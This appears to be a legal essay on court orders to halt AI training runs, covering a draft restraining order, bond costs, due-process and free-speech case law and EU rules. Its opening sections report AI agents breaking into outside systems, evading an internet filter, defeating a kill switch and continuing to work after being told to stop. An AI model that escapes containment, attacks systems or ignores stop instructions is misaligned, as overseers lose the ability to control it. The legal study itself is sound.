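OpenAI took several of these steps voluntarily in the summer of 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. OpenAI says it first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

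A federal TRO lasts at most two weeks without an extension, and a leading developer can at least survive a halt of that length. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Each company, however, chose when to stop and what to exempt.

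OpenAI paused training again in September. On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in the filter that should have kept it off the internet, and reached a public chatbot. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (2026), in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, reported that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run and on 25 September announced a wider pause, but ChatGPT and the public API kept working.

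These times suggest that a developer already watching a run can react within the hour. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed, so a judge shouldn't assume that a developer's kill switch works. Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026) describes a bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require developers to keep the technical ability to suspend or disable powerful models.

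A court order would have to be more specific than OpenAI's description of its September pause. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the pause covered "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly) for our most capable models". A company can use such language because it decides for itself which models count. An engineer who received the same wording in a court order couldn't tell whether last year's model was included, and might face contempt for guessing wrong.

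Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after OpenAI stopped the first run, so the wider pause lasted about six days. Florida had asked for its injunction on 28 September, so a judge could have relied on the voluntary pause for only three days. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared on 24 October, more than three weeks after training resumed. An applicant who accepts a voluntary pause should insist on a day's notice before training resumes.

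According to 北京商报, OpenAI planned to start a new run with more measures to keep the model from straying, rather than resume the one it stopped on 20 September. A developer can resume a halted run from a checkpoint, but may prefer to discard the work if it discovers a problem during the halt.

### Agents that kept working

A respondent can also disobey an order by doing nothing. Capconvert, a search-marketing agency, sued its former employee Benjamin Brown and his new company, Signyl, in a federal court in California for taking trade secrets. It quickly obtained a temporary restraining order. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) explains that the order barred them from using Capconvert's information or any bots or AI agents "developed, trained, or prompted using or with reference ..." that information.

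Brown said he had told his agent to "Stop working" and to disable all its scheduled jobs. The agent kept using Capconvert's data, which he attributed to a "background process remaining alive". On 28 July 2026 a magistrate judge found that he and Signyl had violated the TRO. Brown had a duty not to use any agent that had previously used the data, and the judge said his distinction between the agent's acts and his own "rings hollow". Brown also argued that he was a layman, but the judge answered that nothing suggested he had asked a technical expert whether his method of complying would work.

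An AI developer may have thousands of agents running at once, so it has the same problem on a much larger scale. Typing an instruction to an agent is a poor way to stop it. Engineers need to end the process, cancel its scheduled jobs and revoke its passwords, and then check that nothing has restarted.

Capconvert's wording was broad, since one prompt containing its information was enough to bar an agent from use. When the court granted a preliminary injunction in May, it asked "just how much would a preliminary injunction shut down?" (Tushnet 2026, *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets*). That breadth did little damage to Signyl, which had no clients. The same wording could stop most of a frontier developer's research, because its agents constantly read and reuse one another's code.

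### Microsoft and the No-IP customers

In 2014 Microsoft obtained an order that hurt far more people than it was meant to stop. No-IP, a company in Nevada, gave home computers and small servers permanent internet names that kept working when their numeric addresses changed. Criminals used the service to control infected computers. On 26 June a federal judge in Nevada let Microsoft take over 23 of No-IP's domains without telling the company. The security news site Krebs on Security (2014) reported that Microsoft was supposed to block about 18,400 names used by criminals and let all other traffic through.

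Microsoft's servers couldn't handle the traffic. By No-IP's count, the takeover cut off nearly 5 million names belonging to 1.8 million customers. No-IP told Krebs on Security that it found only a little more than 2,000 of the listed names still active. That is roughly 2,500 names cut off for each active target.

No-IP first heard of Microsoft's complaint at 7 a.m. on 30 June, when someone knocked on its chief executive's door and handed him the order. Microsoft had argued that a warning would let the criminals move to another provider. The digital-rights group EFF replied that this justified hiding the case from the criminals but not from No-IP, which could have told the judge about its millions of lawful users. Microsoft's only mention of other users was the phrase "if there are any such sub-domains at all". Microsoft had also argued that No-IP's owner would "suffer no harm" because the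 free service earned no known income, according to a passage of its motion quoted by a reader of the SANS Internet Storm Center.

EFF also objected that the judge had ordered domain name registries to transfer No-IP's domains, although Rule 65 allows a judge to bind only the parties and those working with them.

Microsoft began returning the domains after two days, but the last customers waited nearly a week (Lemos, 2014, *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*). Microsoft blamed a "technical error", according to Techdirt's *After Microsoft Returns All Of No-IP's Seized Domains And Settles Lawsuit*. It apologized to the customers and settled with No-IP's owner in July, accepting that the owner was "not knowingly involved" with the malware. Courthouse News reports that Microsoft later won a $750,000 judgment against the two men it accused of writing the malware.

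The order was narrowly worded, but it depended on a filter that failed. An order to block only the dangerous uses of a chatbot could fail in the same way. If the developer can't separate those uses from the rest in time, it may have to shut down the whole service to avoid contempt. The judge should ask an engineer whether the filter exists and has handled as much traffic as the chatbot gets.

### A draft for the worked case

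Suppose the applicant telephones the developer on Monday morning, with 72 hours of the run left, and the judge signs an order at 11 a.m. on Tuesday. After stating the reasons, the order could read:

> 1. Within one hour of receiving this order, the respondent must save a complete checkpoint of the training run named Run 7 at the Northfield data centre. It must then stop all computation that changes the weights of Run 7, or any copy of them, at any site, until 11:00 a.m. on Wednesday 9 December.
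> 2. Until the same time, the respondent must not publish the weights of Run 7, move them out of Northfield or run them for any purpose. This covers the weights in every saved checkpoint, and applies whether the action is taken by a person, a scheduled job or an AI agent.
> 3. Until the same time, the respondent must not delete or alter any existing log or checkpoint of Run 7.
> 4. Within four hours of receiving this order, the respondent must file a statement, sworn by an engineer who has checked the systems, describing how it has complied.
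> 5. The respondent may use the same chips for other work and may continue every service it already offers to the public.
> 6. This order binds the following once they have actual notice of it: the respondent; its officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys; and anyone in active concert or participation with any of them.

An order can name the work that must stop, for example "Run 7 at the Northfield data centre". These names are invented, but the applicant's engineer could supply the real ones. Anyone at the data centre can tell whether a named run is still going, but an order not to exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations would leave the developer's staff arguing about how to count them.

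To be "a complete checkpoint," the copy must include everything needed to resume. Otherwise the developer could lose almost three months of training because of a one-day pause.

Without the words *"changes the weights of Run 7, or of any copy of them, at any site"*, the developer could load the last checkpoint in another data centre and finish the run there. The words also cover fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of data.

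An order that runs "until 11:00 a.m. on Wednesday" lets the engineers restart at that hour without waiting for a lawyer to call. It also gives the applicant a good reason to deliver the order quickly, because late delivery shortens the halt.

An order not to "run them for any purpose" bans even safety tests. That is tolerable for a day, but a longer order would need an exception for such tests.

The order specifies "scheduled jobs and AI agents as well as people" because the engineers who have to comply may not have read *Capconvert*. After that case, a court would probably treat an agent's acts as the developer's even without those words.

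*"An engineer who has checked the systems must swear to it."* A manager's assurance isn't enough, as Brown's unsupported account of his own agent shows.

Letting the developer use the chips for other work keeps them earning money and protects existing customers. The developer could in theory start another forbidden run on them, but at the speed assumed here, that run would take 29 days to pass the limit.

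### Who pays for a mistake

Under Rule 65(c), a federal judge can issue a TRO or preliminary injunction only if the applicant gives security. The court sets the amount it considers proper to cover the costs and damages of a party it wrongfully restrains. The security is usually a bond, in which an insurer or similar company promises to pay up to a stated sum.

Judges have set very different amounts of security. In *Stirling Mortimer Global Property Fund PCC Limited v. Roberts*, Navarro (2013), who was also the judge in the No-IP case, required only $1,000 per defendant for a TRO. In another Nevada case, *Evergreen Research and Marketing, LLC v. Mystical Distributing Co. Ltd* (2015), the court refused a TRO because the applicant's papers gave inconsistent estimates of harm and no adequate guidance on how much security the other side needed. Evergreen could apply again, but an applicant with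 72 hours can't spare a day, so it should include the security calculation in its first application.

The size of the bond matters more in the United States than elsewhere because a wrongly restrained company can usually recover no more than that amount. If the judge sets the bond at $1,000 and the developer loses $7.2 million, the developer normally bears the rest of the loss.

English judges instead require an undertaking in damages, which is the applicant's promise to compensate the respondent if the court later decides that the order caused a loss the applicant should pay for. The promise has no cap, and the judge can require a bank guarantee or a payment into court to back it. The judge can also extend it to people outside the lawsuit, such as the developer's customers. Rule 65(c) protects only parties, so No-IP's customers could not have recovered anything under it.

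Under Article 17E of the UNCITRAL Model Law, a tribunal may require security for an interim measure but must require it for a preliminary order, unless it considers security inappropriate or unnecessary. Article 17G makes the applicant liable for the costs and damages that either one causes to any party, if the tribunal later decides that it should not have granted the measure or order in the circumstances. That liability isn't limited to the amount of the security.

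Governments are often exempt from these rules. The federal rule exempts the United States, its officers and its agencies but does not mention the states. Idaho Supreme Court rules exempt the state and its subdivisions but let other wrongly restrained parties recover reasonable attorney's fees. Florida's rule lets a judge waive security when the state seeks the order, so Florida benefited in this way too when the OpenAI case returned to state court. English courts usually don't require an undertaking from a public authority that is enforcing the law, and the UK Supreme Court confirmed this for the financial regulator in 2013.

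The usual justification is that the risk of having to pay should not deter officials from enforcing the law. That is reasonable, but it means an innocent developer can lose $100 million for the public's benefit and get nothing back.

### The cost of two idle weeks

At the worked case's assumed rate of $3 per chip per hour, a 14-day halt that left every chip idle would cost $100.8 million.

Current prices support the assumption. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip, runs at roughly the speed assumed here. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October 2026, and that the median advertised price that week was about $3.53.

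| Length of halt | At $2.74 an hour | At $3 an hour | At $3.53 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | $6.6 million | $7.2 million | $8.5 million |
| 72 hours | $19.7 million | $21.6 million | $25.4 million |
| 14 days | $92.1 million | $100.8 million | $118.6 million |

A developer with newer chips would have higher costs, and one with a large long-term contract might pay less per chip, so the judge should ask for the developer's actual bills. If the developer moves half the chips to other work of equal value, the loss from a 14-day halt falls to $50.4 million.

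The loss from falling behind competitors is harder to estimate. Suppose the finished model would earn an extra $10 million a day until a rival's better model replaced it on a fixed date. Releasing it 14 days late would cost $140 million, more than the cost of the idle chips. But nobody knows that date in advance, and a rival might use the delay to sign customers to multi-year contracts. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that chip rental prices and the prices developers charge per token moved in opposite directions in 2026. A judge therefore can't estimate lost sales from the cost of computing.

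Developers clearly worry about falling behind rivals during a pause. When OpenAI announced its summer pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the company and Anthropic might have different release schedules as both prepared to go public. Nolan described the fear that customers would defect to a more capable rival. But OpenAI accepted that risk twice in three months, so it would struggle to persuade a judge that one more day of delay would be ruinous.

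Politicians may object that a halt could lose the country its lead in AI, a loss that no bond covers. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes President Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China. A developer can't claim damages for that loss, but it can ask the judge to weigh it as part of the public interest.

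### Can anyone but a state afford it?

A bond of $100.8 million would bar nearly every private applicant. A bonding company might charge a fee of 1 or 2 percent, but it would probably also demand collateral for the whole sum, which an engineer, a campaign group or a university laboratory could not provide. A rival developer might be able to, so very large bonds would leave the procedure mainly to governments and to the companies that profit most from a competitor's delay.

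Public-interest groups have often persuaded American judges to reduce the bond. In 1975, when Friends of the Earth was fighting an expansion of San Francisco's airport, the Ninth Circuit cut the bond from $4.5 million to $1,000. Judges reason that Congress can't have wanted only rich people to enforce environmental laws. An applicant trying to enforce an AI red line could make a similar argument, at least if a statute gave it the right to sue. The argument is weaker for an investor enforcing a private contract.

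The Seventh Circuit took the opposite approach in 2000, in a dispute over infant formula advertisements. It told judges to err on the high side when setting bonds, because a developer can't recover the shortfall if the bond is too low, while a bond that is too high costs the applicant only the extra fee. This works for an applicant that can get a large bond, as the formula maker could, but offers little to one that can't get a bond at all.

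A public fund could protect both sides by providing the security for applicants who had strong evidence but little money, and by paying the developer if the order proved wrong. Ontario's Class Proceedings Fund does something similar for class actions. It can pay the defendant's legal costs when an approved plaintiff loses, and it takes a share of the award when the plaintiff wins. An AI fund would have no awards to share, so a government or a levy on large developers would have to finance it.

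If the fund backed ten 24-hour pauses a year in cases like this one, it would need to guarantee $72 million. If four of them proved wrong, it would pay $28.8 million. Applicants might become careless with someone else's money, so each should risk some of its own, perhaps 2 percent of the guarantee, or $144,000 for a one-day pause. The fund should also cover orders obtained by governments, since the developer's loss is the same whoever applied.

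The simplest remedy is a shorter halt, since one idle day costs a fourteenth as much as two weeks. Paragraph 5 of the draft order should reduce the cost further. An applicant that still can't afford the security could drop the pause and ask only for the limits on the weights and logs. The developer could then finish its run, and a bond of a few thousand dollars might be enough to cover those limits for a day or two.

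## Checking the order against the right to be heard

A developer that receives an order like the one drafted above can object that the court had no right to bind a company it had not heard. In the United States, the objection rests on the Constitution, which forbids federal and state governments from taking anyone's property without due process of law. The rule protects companies as well as people, and it applies even when a private party asks for the order, because a judge issues it and public officials enforce it. In Europe, the developer would rely on the right to a fair trial.

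### Four American cases and a test

Margarita Fuentes bought a stove and a stereo from Firestone on installments, then quarreled with the company about repairs to the stove. Firestone applied to a Florida court clerk, and a deputy sheriff took both items before any judge had looked at the dispute. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held, four to three, that a state could not let a seller have goods seized without some kind of hearing first, even though Fuentes might have owed the money. Returning the stove after a later hearing would not undo the wrongful taking.

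The Court recognized "extraordinary situations" in which officials could seize property first and hold the hearing later. Its past cases had met three conditions:

- the seizure was directly necessary to protect an important public interest;
- there was a special need to act very promptly;
- a government official had decided, under a narrowly drawn statute, that this particular seizure was necessary.

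The examples included contaminated food, mislabeled drugs and a failing bank. A regulator that stopped a release of dangerous weights under a statute written for that purpose would be in much the same position as a health inspector who finds a warehouse of bad meat. The applicant in the worked case is a private party enforcing a contract, so it doesn't meet the third condition and may not meet the first. But the Court accepted that a creditor might sometimes show an immediate danger that a debtor would destroy or hide the goods.

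Two years later, in *Mitchell v. W.T. Grant Co.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court made it easier for private applicants to get an order without a prior hearing. A store said that Lawrence Mitchell owed $574.17 on a refrigerator, a range, a stereo and a washing machine, and a New Orleans judge ordered their seizure without telling him. Justice White, who had dissented in *Fuentes*, wrote for the majority and upheld the order. He noted that a judge had issued it based on sworn facts, after the store promised a bond of $1,125, and that Mitchell could demand an immediate hearing at which the store would have to prove its case. The store also had its own legal interest in the goods, and documents could settle most of the questions. White added that "the notice itself may furnish a warning to the debtor acting in bad faith."

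The U.S. Supreme Court relied on *Fuentes* again the year after *Mitchell*, when it struck down a Georgia procedure that a creditor had used to freeze a company's bank account. Some lawyers had thought *Mitchell* implicitly overruled *Fuentes*.

Judges now use the test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about a man who lost his disability benefits. They weigh three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and the likely value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards. The Court held that the government could stop the payments before a full hearing, but George Eldridge had already received a letter explaining the proposed decision and answered it in writing. The case therefore supports a short, informal hearing much better than it supports acting in secret.

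Fifteen years later the Court adapted the test for disputes between private parties. John DiGiovanni claimed that Brian Doehr had assaulted him, and wanted a $75,000 claim registered against Doehr's house in case he won. His sworn statement consisted of five one-sentence paragraphs, and a Connecticut judge granted the request two days later without telling Doehr. The U.S. Supreme Court found this unconstitutional in *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991). Doehr could still live in the house, but even a partial or temporary restriction on property required due process. Unlike a debt, which a judge can check from documents, the question of who started a fight can't be settled from one man's account. DiGiovanni also had no evidence that Doehr was about to sell or mortgage the house.

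In such cases, the third factor is mainly the applicant's interest, with some regard for the government's. Four justices would also have required a bond in every case, even after a hearing.

A judge who receives an application to halt AI work without notice could turn these cases into four questions:

1. Is the applicant a public official acting under a narrow statute against an urgent public danger? If so, *Fuentes* may allow the order.
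2. If not, is there sworn evidence of an emergency, such as a respondent who would destroy, move or hide the disputed thing if warned? Without one, *Doehr* requires a hearing first.
3. Does the application have the safeguards that saved the order in *Mitchell*: a judge, specific facts that documents can largely prove, security and an immediate hearing?
4. Do the *Mathews* factors favor acting first? The judge should answer this separately for each thing the order forbids.

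### The three factors in the worked case

The applicant wants the developer to pause the run, leave the weights where they are and keep the logs.

A day's pause would cost the developer about $7.2 million, but that won't drive it "to the wall", as the Court once feared losing wages would do to families. The developer also has almost nothing to lose if it can't move the weights or delete the logs that day, unless it has planned a release.

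The risk of a mistake is greater than in a dispute over a debt but smaller than in one over a fist fight. A judge can check the applicant's arithmetic, but the papers may omit that half the chips were serving customers, or that someone on the applicant's own staff had agreed by email to a higher limit. The developer could point out either fact in a short telephone call, so the call is a very valuable safeguard.

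Suppose one application in five is mistaken and a two-hour delay for a call would expose half of the mistakes. If each order would pause work for one day, the call would save an average of $720,000 per application. The delay is less than 0.1 percent of a 90-day run. The call would be worth making even if the assumed rates were several times too high.

The pause and the other restrictions differ most on the applicant's interest. If the judge waits two hours before pausing the run, the applicant suffers two more hours of a breach that has already lasted about two months. But a dishonest developer with two hours' warning of an order about the weights can copy them all in half that time. The applicant may also mention the danger to the public, but under *Doehr* a private party's case has to rest mainly on its own interest.

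The factors therefore favor giving the developer notice before ordering a pause. They can favor an order without notice for the weights and logs if the applicant has evidence that this developer would misuse a warning.

### Lawyers who answer the telephone

The developer can argue that urgency alone would hardly ever justify an order without notice, because its lawyers can be reached within the hour and a court that has time to hear them has no excuse for not doing so.

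The premise that a developer's lawyers can be reached is true of every large developer. OpenAI's lawyers, for example, replied to Jane Doe's lawyers on the day her notice arrived. The premise may be false of a small foreign laboratory, or of someone who publishes weights under a pseudonym. Applicants who say they could not reach anyone should list the numbers they called.

Even if the judge reaches the company's lawyer, the lawyer may not be able to give an informed answer. A general counsel woken at 11 p.m. may never have heard of Run 7 and may need hours to find an engineer who can explain it. But the judge can still ask whether the company will promise to leave the weights alone until noon, which the lawyer can answer without an engineer. A promise made to a court is usually enforceable like an order.

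The last premise is weaker because it confuses telling the developer about the application with hearing the developer's side. If an upload will finish in 20 minutes, a judge may have to sign the order before the developer's lawyer has read the papers, but the applicant still has time to call the developer. In the Texas deportation case, the Supreme Court acted before the government had filed its answer, but the government's lawyers knew about the request. Urgency can leave almost no time for a hearing, but it rarely explains why the applicant kept the application secret.

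The applicant can reply that the warning itself is dangerous, because the developer may use the time to finish the run or copy the weights. The concern about finishing the run is weak. A warning would hardly speed up the run, since adding thousands of chips at short notice is difficult. The developer could declare the latest checkpoint finished, but that checkpoint exists with or without a warning. If only three hours of the run remain, it may finish during the notice period, but those hours add less than 0.2 percent to the computation.

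If the developer is telephoned before the order is made, there is a serious possibility that it will copy the weights. But the applicant still needs evidence about this particular developer, because every developer can copy its own weights. Useful evidence would include an instruction to prepare a server abroad in case of a lawsuit, or proof that managers deleted logs during an earlier dispute. *Mitchell* refers to debtors acting in bad faith, and *Doehr* requires a "properly supported claim" that the property is about to disappear.

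A developer could also defeat the application by moving a release forward, before there is any order to disobey. Some courts ask whether the respondent would have disregarded a direct order, but that test does not cover this risk. The applicant should instead show that the upload is ready and that the developer has moved releases forward in the past.

A judge could reasonably accept weaker evidence of bad faith for an order that only keeps the weights in place for four hours, since a mistake would do the developer so little harm. But the judge should still require some evidence, because otherwise every applicant would routinely ask for secrecy, as trademark owners in Chicago did.

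| What the order would stop | What could happen during four hours' notice | Notice the developer should get |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a training run | About 0.2 percent more of a 90-day run | At least four hours |
| Starting a run | The run may begin, but the court can still stop it | A day, if the start date allows |
| Internal use of a model | Usually little, but an agent already attacking other systems could do serious damage | A few hours; in an attack, a call just before the order |
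| Offering a service to the public | Four more hours of a harm that has usually lasted for weeks | A day or more |
| Publishing weights | Strangers may download copies that nobody can retrieve | A call at least, unless evidence of a rushed upload justifies none and free-speech law allows it |
| Copying weights or deleting logs in secret | The developer may finish before the hearing | None, if there is evidence of bad faith |

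Secrecy is therefore the main remaining ground for halting work before the developer has been heard, and it mostly applies to weights and records. Urgency can also justify acting before the hearing is complete, mainly when an upload or an attack is minutes away.

Another way to protect the logs is a search warrant, which prosecutors could seek if the suspected breach was also a crime. *Fuentes* expressly exempted search warrants from its hearing requirement, because judges issue them on probable cause and a suspect who hears of one may destroy the evidence. A warrant could therefore secure a copy of the logs without warning the developer, but it would not stop the run.

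A contract clause that allows a pause without notice, like the one suggested earlier for arbitration, must be explicit. The Court has let a company waive its right to a hearing where corporate lawyers had negotiated the clause. But it found no waiver in Fuentes's contract, whose small print said only that the seller could take back the goods.

### When the order restrains speech

Secrecy is easiest to justify when the developer is about to publish its weights, but that is also when its free-speech argument is strongest.

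On 6 August 1966 the National States Rights Party, a white supremacist group, held a racist rally in Princess Anne, Maryland, and announced another for the next evening. Local officials obtained a ten-day order against further rallies without trying to contact the group. The U.S. Supreme Court set the order aside in *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968). It accepted that courts may sometimes issue short restraining orders without notice, but said they may not do so against speech unless the applicant shows that it is impossible to notify the other side. The officials could hardly have shown that, because they delivered the order to some of the speakers at 6:10 p.m. on the day they obtained it.

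The right to ask for a hearing on two days' notice didn't cure the problem, because by then the rally would have been over. The Court also thought a judge needs to hear from both sides to draft an order no wider than necessary. It left open whether a very short order might be justified if the other side or its lawyers were unavailable, "or perhaps for other reasons."

An applicant seeking an order against an AI developer would have to show that its case falls within those last words. Because the applicant can usually reach the developer, it would have to argue that warning the developer would cause the upload. The Court has never said whether that argument is enough.

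A judge heard the other side first even when the government warned of nuclear war. In March 1979 the government asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) records that Judge Robert Warren issued a restraining order on 9 March "after hearing from both parties", and granted a preliminary injunction later that month. He described a disparity of risk between the two possible mistakes. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all."

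The reasoning would appeal to anyone who fears that a model could cause a catastrophe. But Warren also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids disclosing restricted data about nuclear weapons and lets the government seek injunctions. He called the statute a "most vital" difference from the Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. No comparable American statute makes the weights of a frontier model restricted data.

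The order against *The Progressive* failed. Others published the information, the government abandoned the case, and the article appeared in November 1979, as MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts. The magazine's writer had pieced together his account partly from public sources, so other people could do the same. An order about unreleased weights might work better, because nobody outside the developer can reconstruct a particular set of weights.

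Courts have not settled whether weights are speech, though several appeals courts have held that computer code can be. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit gave encryption source code First Amendment protection because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but upheld an injunction against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court applied a less demanding test because the injunction targeted what the program did.

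A developer would argue that weights are like code, since researchers study them and publishing them shares knowledge. An opponent would answer that no human wrote the numbers or can read them, and that people download them mainly to run the model. *Corley* offers a sensible middle course, in which publishing weights has some protection but a judge may restrict it because of what the model can do. *Carroll* might still require notice, because the Second Circuit did not decide whether the weaker test also relaxes the notice requirement.

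A person who publishes a leaflet written with a chatbot is plainly speaking, and readers have a right to receive the leaflet. Courts have not settled whether the chatbot's output is also the developer's speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbot as speech. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's outputs or weights are the developer's speech.

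Pausing a training run is much less likely to violate free speech, since it doesn't stop anyone from publishing anything that exists. The developer could point out that the Court has protected some of the steps before publication, for instance by striking down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. But a limit on computation applies regardless of what the model will output. Secretly copying weights to another country doesn't communicate an idea to anyone either. An applicant who wants a secret order should therefore aim it at hidden copying and deletion, and telephone the developer before asking for a ban on publication. An applicant might try to avoid *Carroll* by asking the court to forbid any movement of the weights, but a judge should notice that this would also prevent the developer from publishing them.

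### Fair hearings in Europe

The main European case began with a dispute between neighbors in Malta over the right to hang out washing. One neighbor obtained an injunction, and the other, Mrs M., complained that the court had not heard her. One of the appeal judges who then ruled against her was the uncle of her opponent's lawyer.

The European Court of Human Rights had usually held that the right to a fair trial, in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, did not cover temporary orders, because they decide nothing finally. It changed its position in *Micallef v. Malta* (2009), because national courts were often so slow that an injunction settled the matter for years, and by the time of the trial the harm might be irreversible. Article 6 now applies if the dispute concerns a civil right, such as a right under a contract, and the temporary order effectively decides that right,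 even for a short time. It would probably apply to a pause in the worked case.

The court allowed a judge to postpone some safeguards when an order works only if it is made quickly, but the government must later show that observing them would have unduly defeated the order's purpose. A judge who secretly freezes a developer's weights should therefore record why telephoning the developer first would have defeated the freeze. The judge must be impartial even in an emergency, and Mrs M.'s side won on that ground by eleven votes to six.

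German law is more demanding, at least in cases about speech. In a case that the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) decided on 30 September 2018, a Hamburg court had refused to make a publisher print a reply from someone it had written about. The publisher knew nothing of the application. A higher court then granted the order, still without hearing the publisher, according to Bardehle's *Preliminary injunction proceedings in Germany*.

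The Constitutional Court held that both orders violated procedural equality of arms, the principle that each side must have a fair chance to present its case. Grünecker's *The defendant must be heard in preliminary injunction proceedings regarding press law* explains that urgency may justify skipping an oral hearing but does not by itself justify skipping the other side's answer. The court accepted that a judge may hear the respondent afterwards if a warning would defeat the order's purpose, but did not think press cases normally require surprise.

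By April 2019 the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2019) considered the requirements for speech cases clear, but lower courts kept breaking them. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Erfolgreicher Eilantrag in einer äußerungsrechtlichen Eilsache* (2020) concerns a Berlin court that had told an applicant how to improve its request without giving the other side a chance to comment. The same could easily happen in an AI case. If a judge tells the applicant that its electricity figures are insufficient and receives better ones an hour later, the developer should hear about both the advice and the new figures.

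The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Order of 24 May 2023* (2023) comes close to adopting the argument about reachable lawyers. Under the order, a court may generally decide against a respondent unheard only if it could not have given the respondent a chance to answer even by telephone, email or fax. The case concerned speech, but the court has said that equality of arms also applies to injunctions in unfair-competition cases, so a developer could invoke the principle in a contract dispute. However, preventing a secret transfer of weights is a much better reason to act without warning than stopping a disputed newspaper article.

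### The hearing rule in the EU AI Act

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Article 94 covers the provider's right to be heard by applying Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, an older product safety law. Both AI Act articles have applied since 2 August 2026, although providers have until 2 August 2027 to meet their obligations for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

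Article 18 normally gives the company at least ten working days to be heard before the authority acts. If this is impossible because the measure is urgently needed to protect health, safety or another public interest covered by the relevant law, the authority can act first. It must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. In every case it must state its exact grounds and tell the company how to challenge the decision.

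Suppose a developer already sells access to a model in Europe and announces on Monday 7 December that it will publish the weights on Friday 11 December. If the Commission invited comments the same day as the announcement, the ten working days would end on Monday 21 December, ten days after the release. The Commission could reasonably call the case urgent.

Article 18 doesn't expressly provide for a shorter hearing, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure against them. The better reading is that the Commission should use whatever time it has to hear the developer, rather than say nothing until it acts. In this example, it could give the developer until Wednesday evening to reply.

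The rule has two weaknesses in an emergency. "As soon as possible" sets no date, so a developer could wait weeks for its hearing without any deadline being missed. The Commission's request also can't physically stop a developer from uploading its model's weights. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the Commission must hear the developer again before imposing one, and by then the weights could have been public for months.

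## Holding the return hearing

A court that has halted a developer's work based on only one side's evidence still has to hold a return hearing, where the developer gets its first full chance to answer. In a recent federal case in Florida, the court heard the other side and reversed the result within two weeks.

### The Hulk Hogan documentary

On 2 September 2025 two people suing for the estate of Terry Bollea, the wrestler known as Hulk Hogan, asked a federal court in Tampa for a temporary restraining order. They wanted to stop the radio host Bubba the Love Sponge Clem from publishing a documentary about a secretly recorded sex tape of Bollea. A screening was planned for 5 September. On 4 September Judge Tom Barber granted part of the request without notice to Clem. His order barred publication of any part of the tape, on copyright grounds. He refused the rest, including a ban on Clem's making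 "any video content relating to Bollea".

Clem filed his answer on 9 September, and two days later Woltz Films, the company behind the documentary, asked to join the case. Barber heard all three sides on 17 September. He dissolved the TRO that day, one day before it would have expired, and refused a preliminary injunction. The *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) gives three main reasons.

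The plaintiffs had sworn that they were the estate's representatives, but no court had yet appointed them, so they had no authority to sue. "Mistakes happen," Barber wrote, but a lawyer for Woltz Films had pointed this one out on 5 September, and the plaintiffs never corrected it.

They had also misdescribed the film. Clem did not own, produce or distribute it. The film used 14 clips that Woltz Films had taken from news reports, totalling 38 seconds out of two and a half hours. Copyright law allows limited copying for comment and reporting, and Barber thought this use very likely qualified.

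Finally, another judge on the same court had refused Bollea an injunction over the same tape in 2012, and a Florida appeals court had later reversed an injunction he won in state court, calling it an unconstitutional restraint on speech. Barber called it "disappointing to say the least" that the plaintiffs mentioned neither ruling, even though one of their lawyers had worked on the earlier litigation.

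Clem and Woltz Films raised the first two points. They hadn't cited the 2012 ruling either, so the court presumably found it on its own once it had more than two days to look. A return hearing therefore corrects mistakes partly because the judge has had more time to research the law.

Woltz Films had to ask to join a dispute about its own film. The same could happen to a cloud company or subsidiary that runs chips for a developer, so a judge who halts a training run should ask at once who else the order affects.

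### Serving the papers and fixing a date

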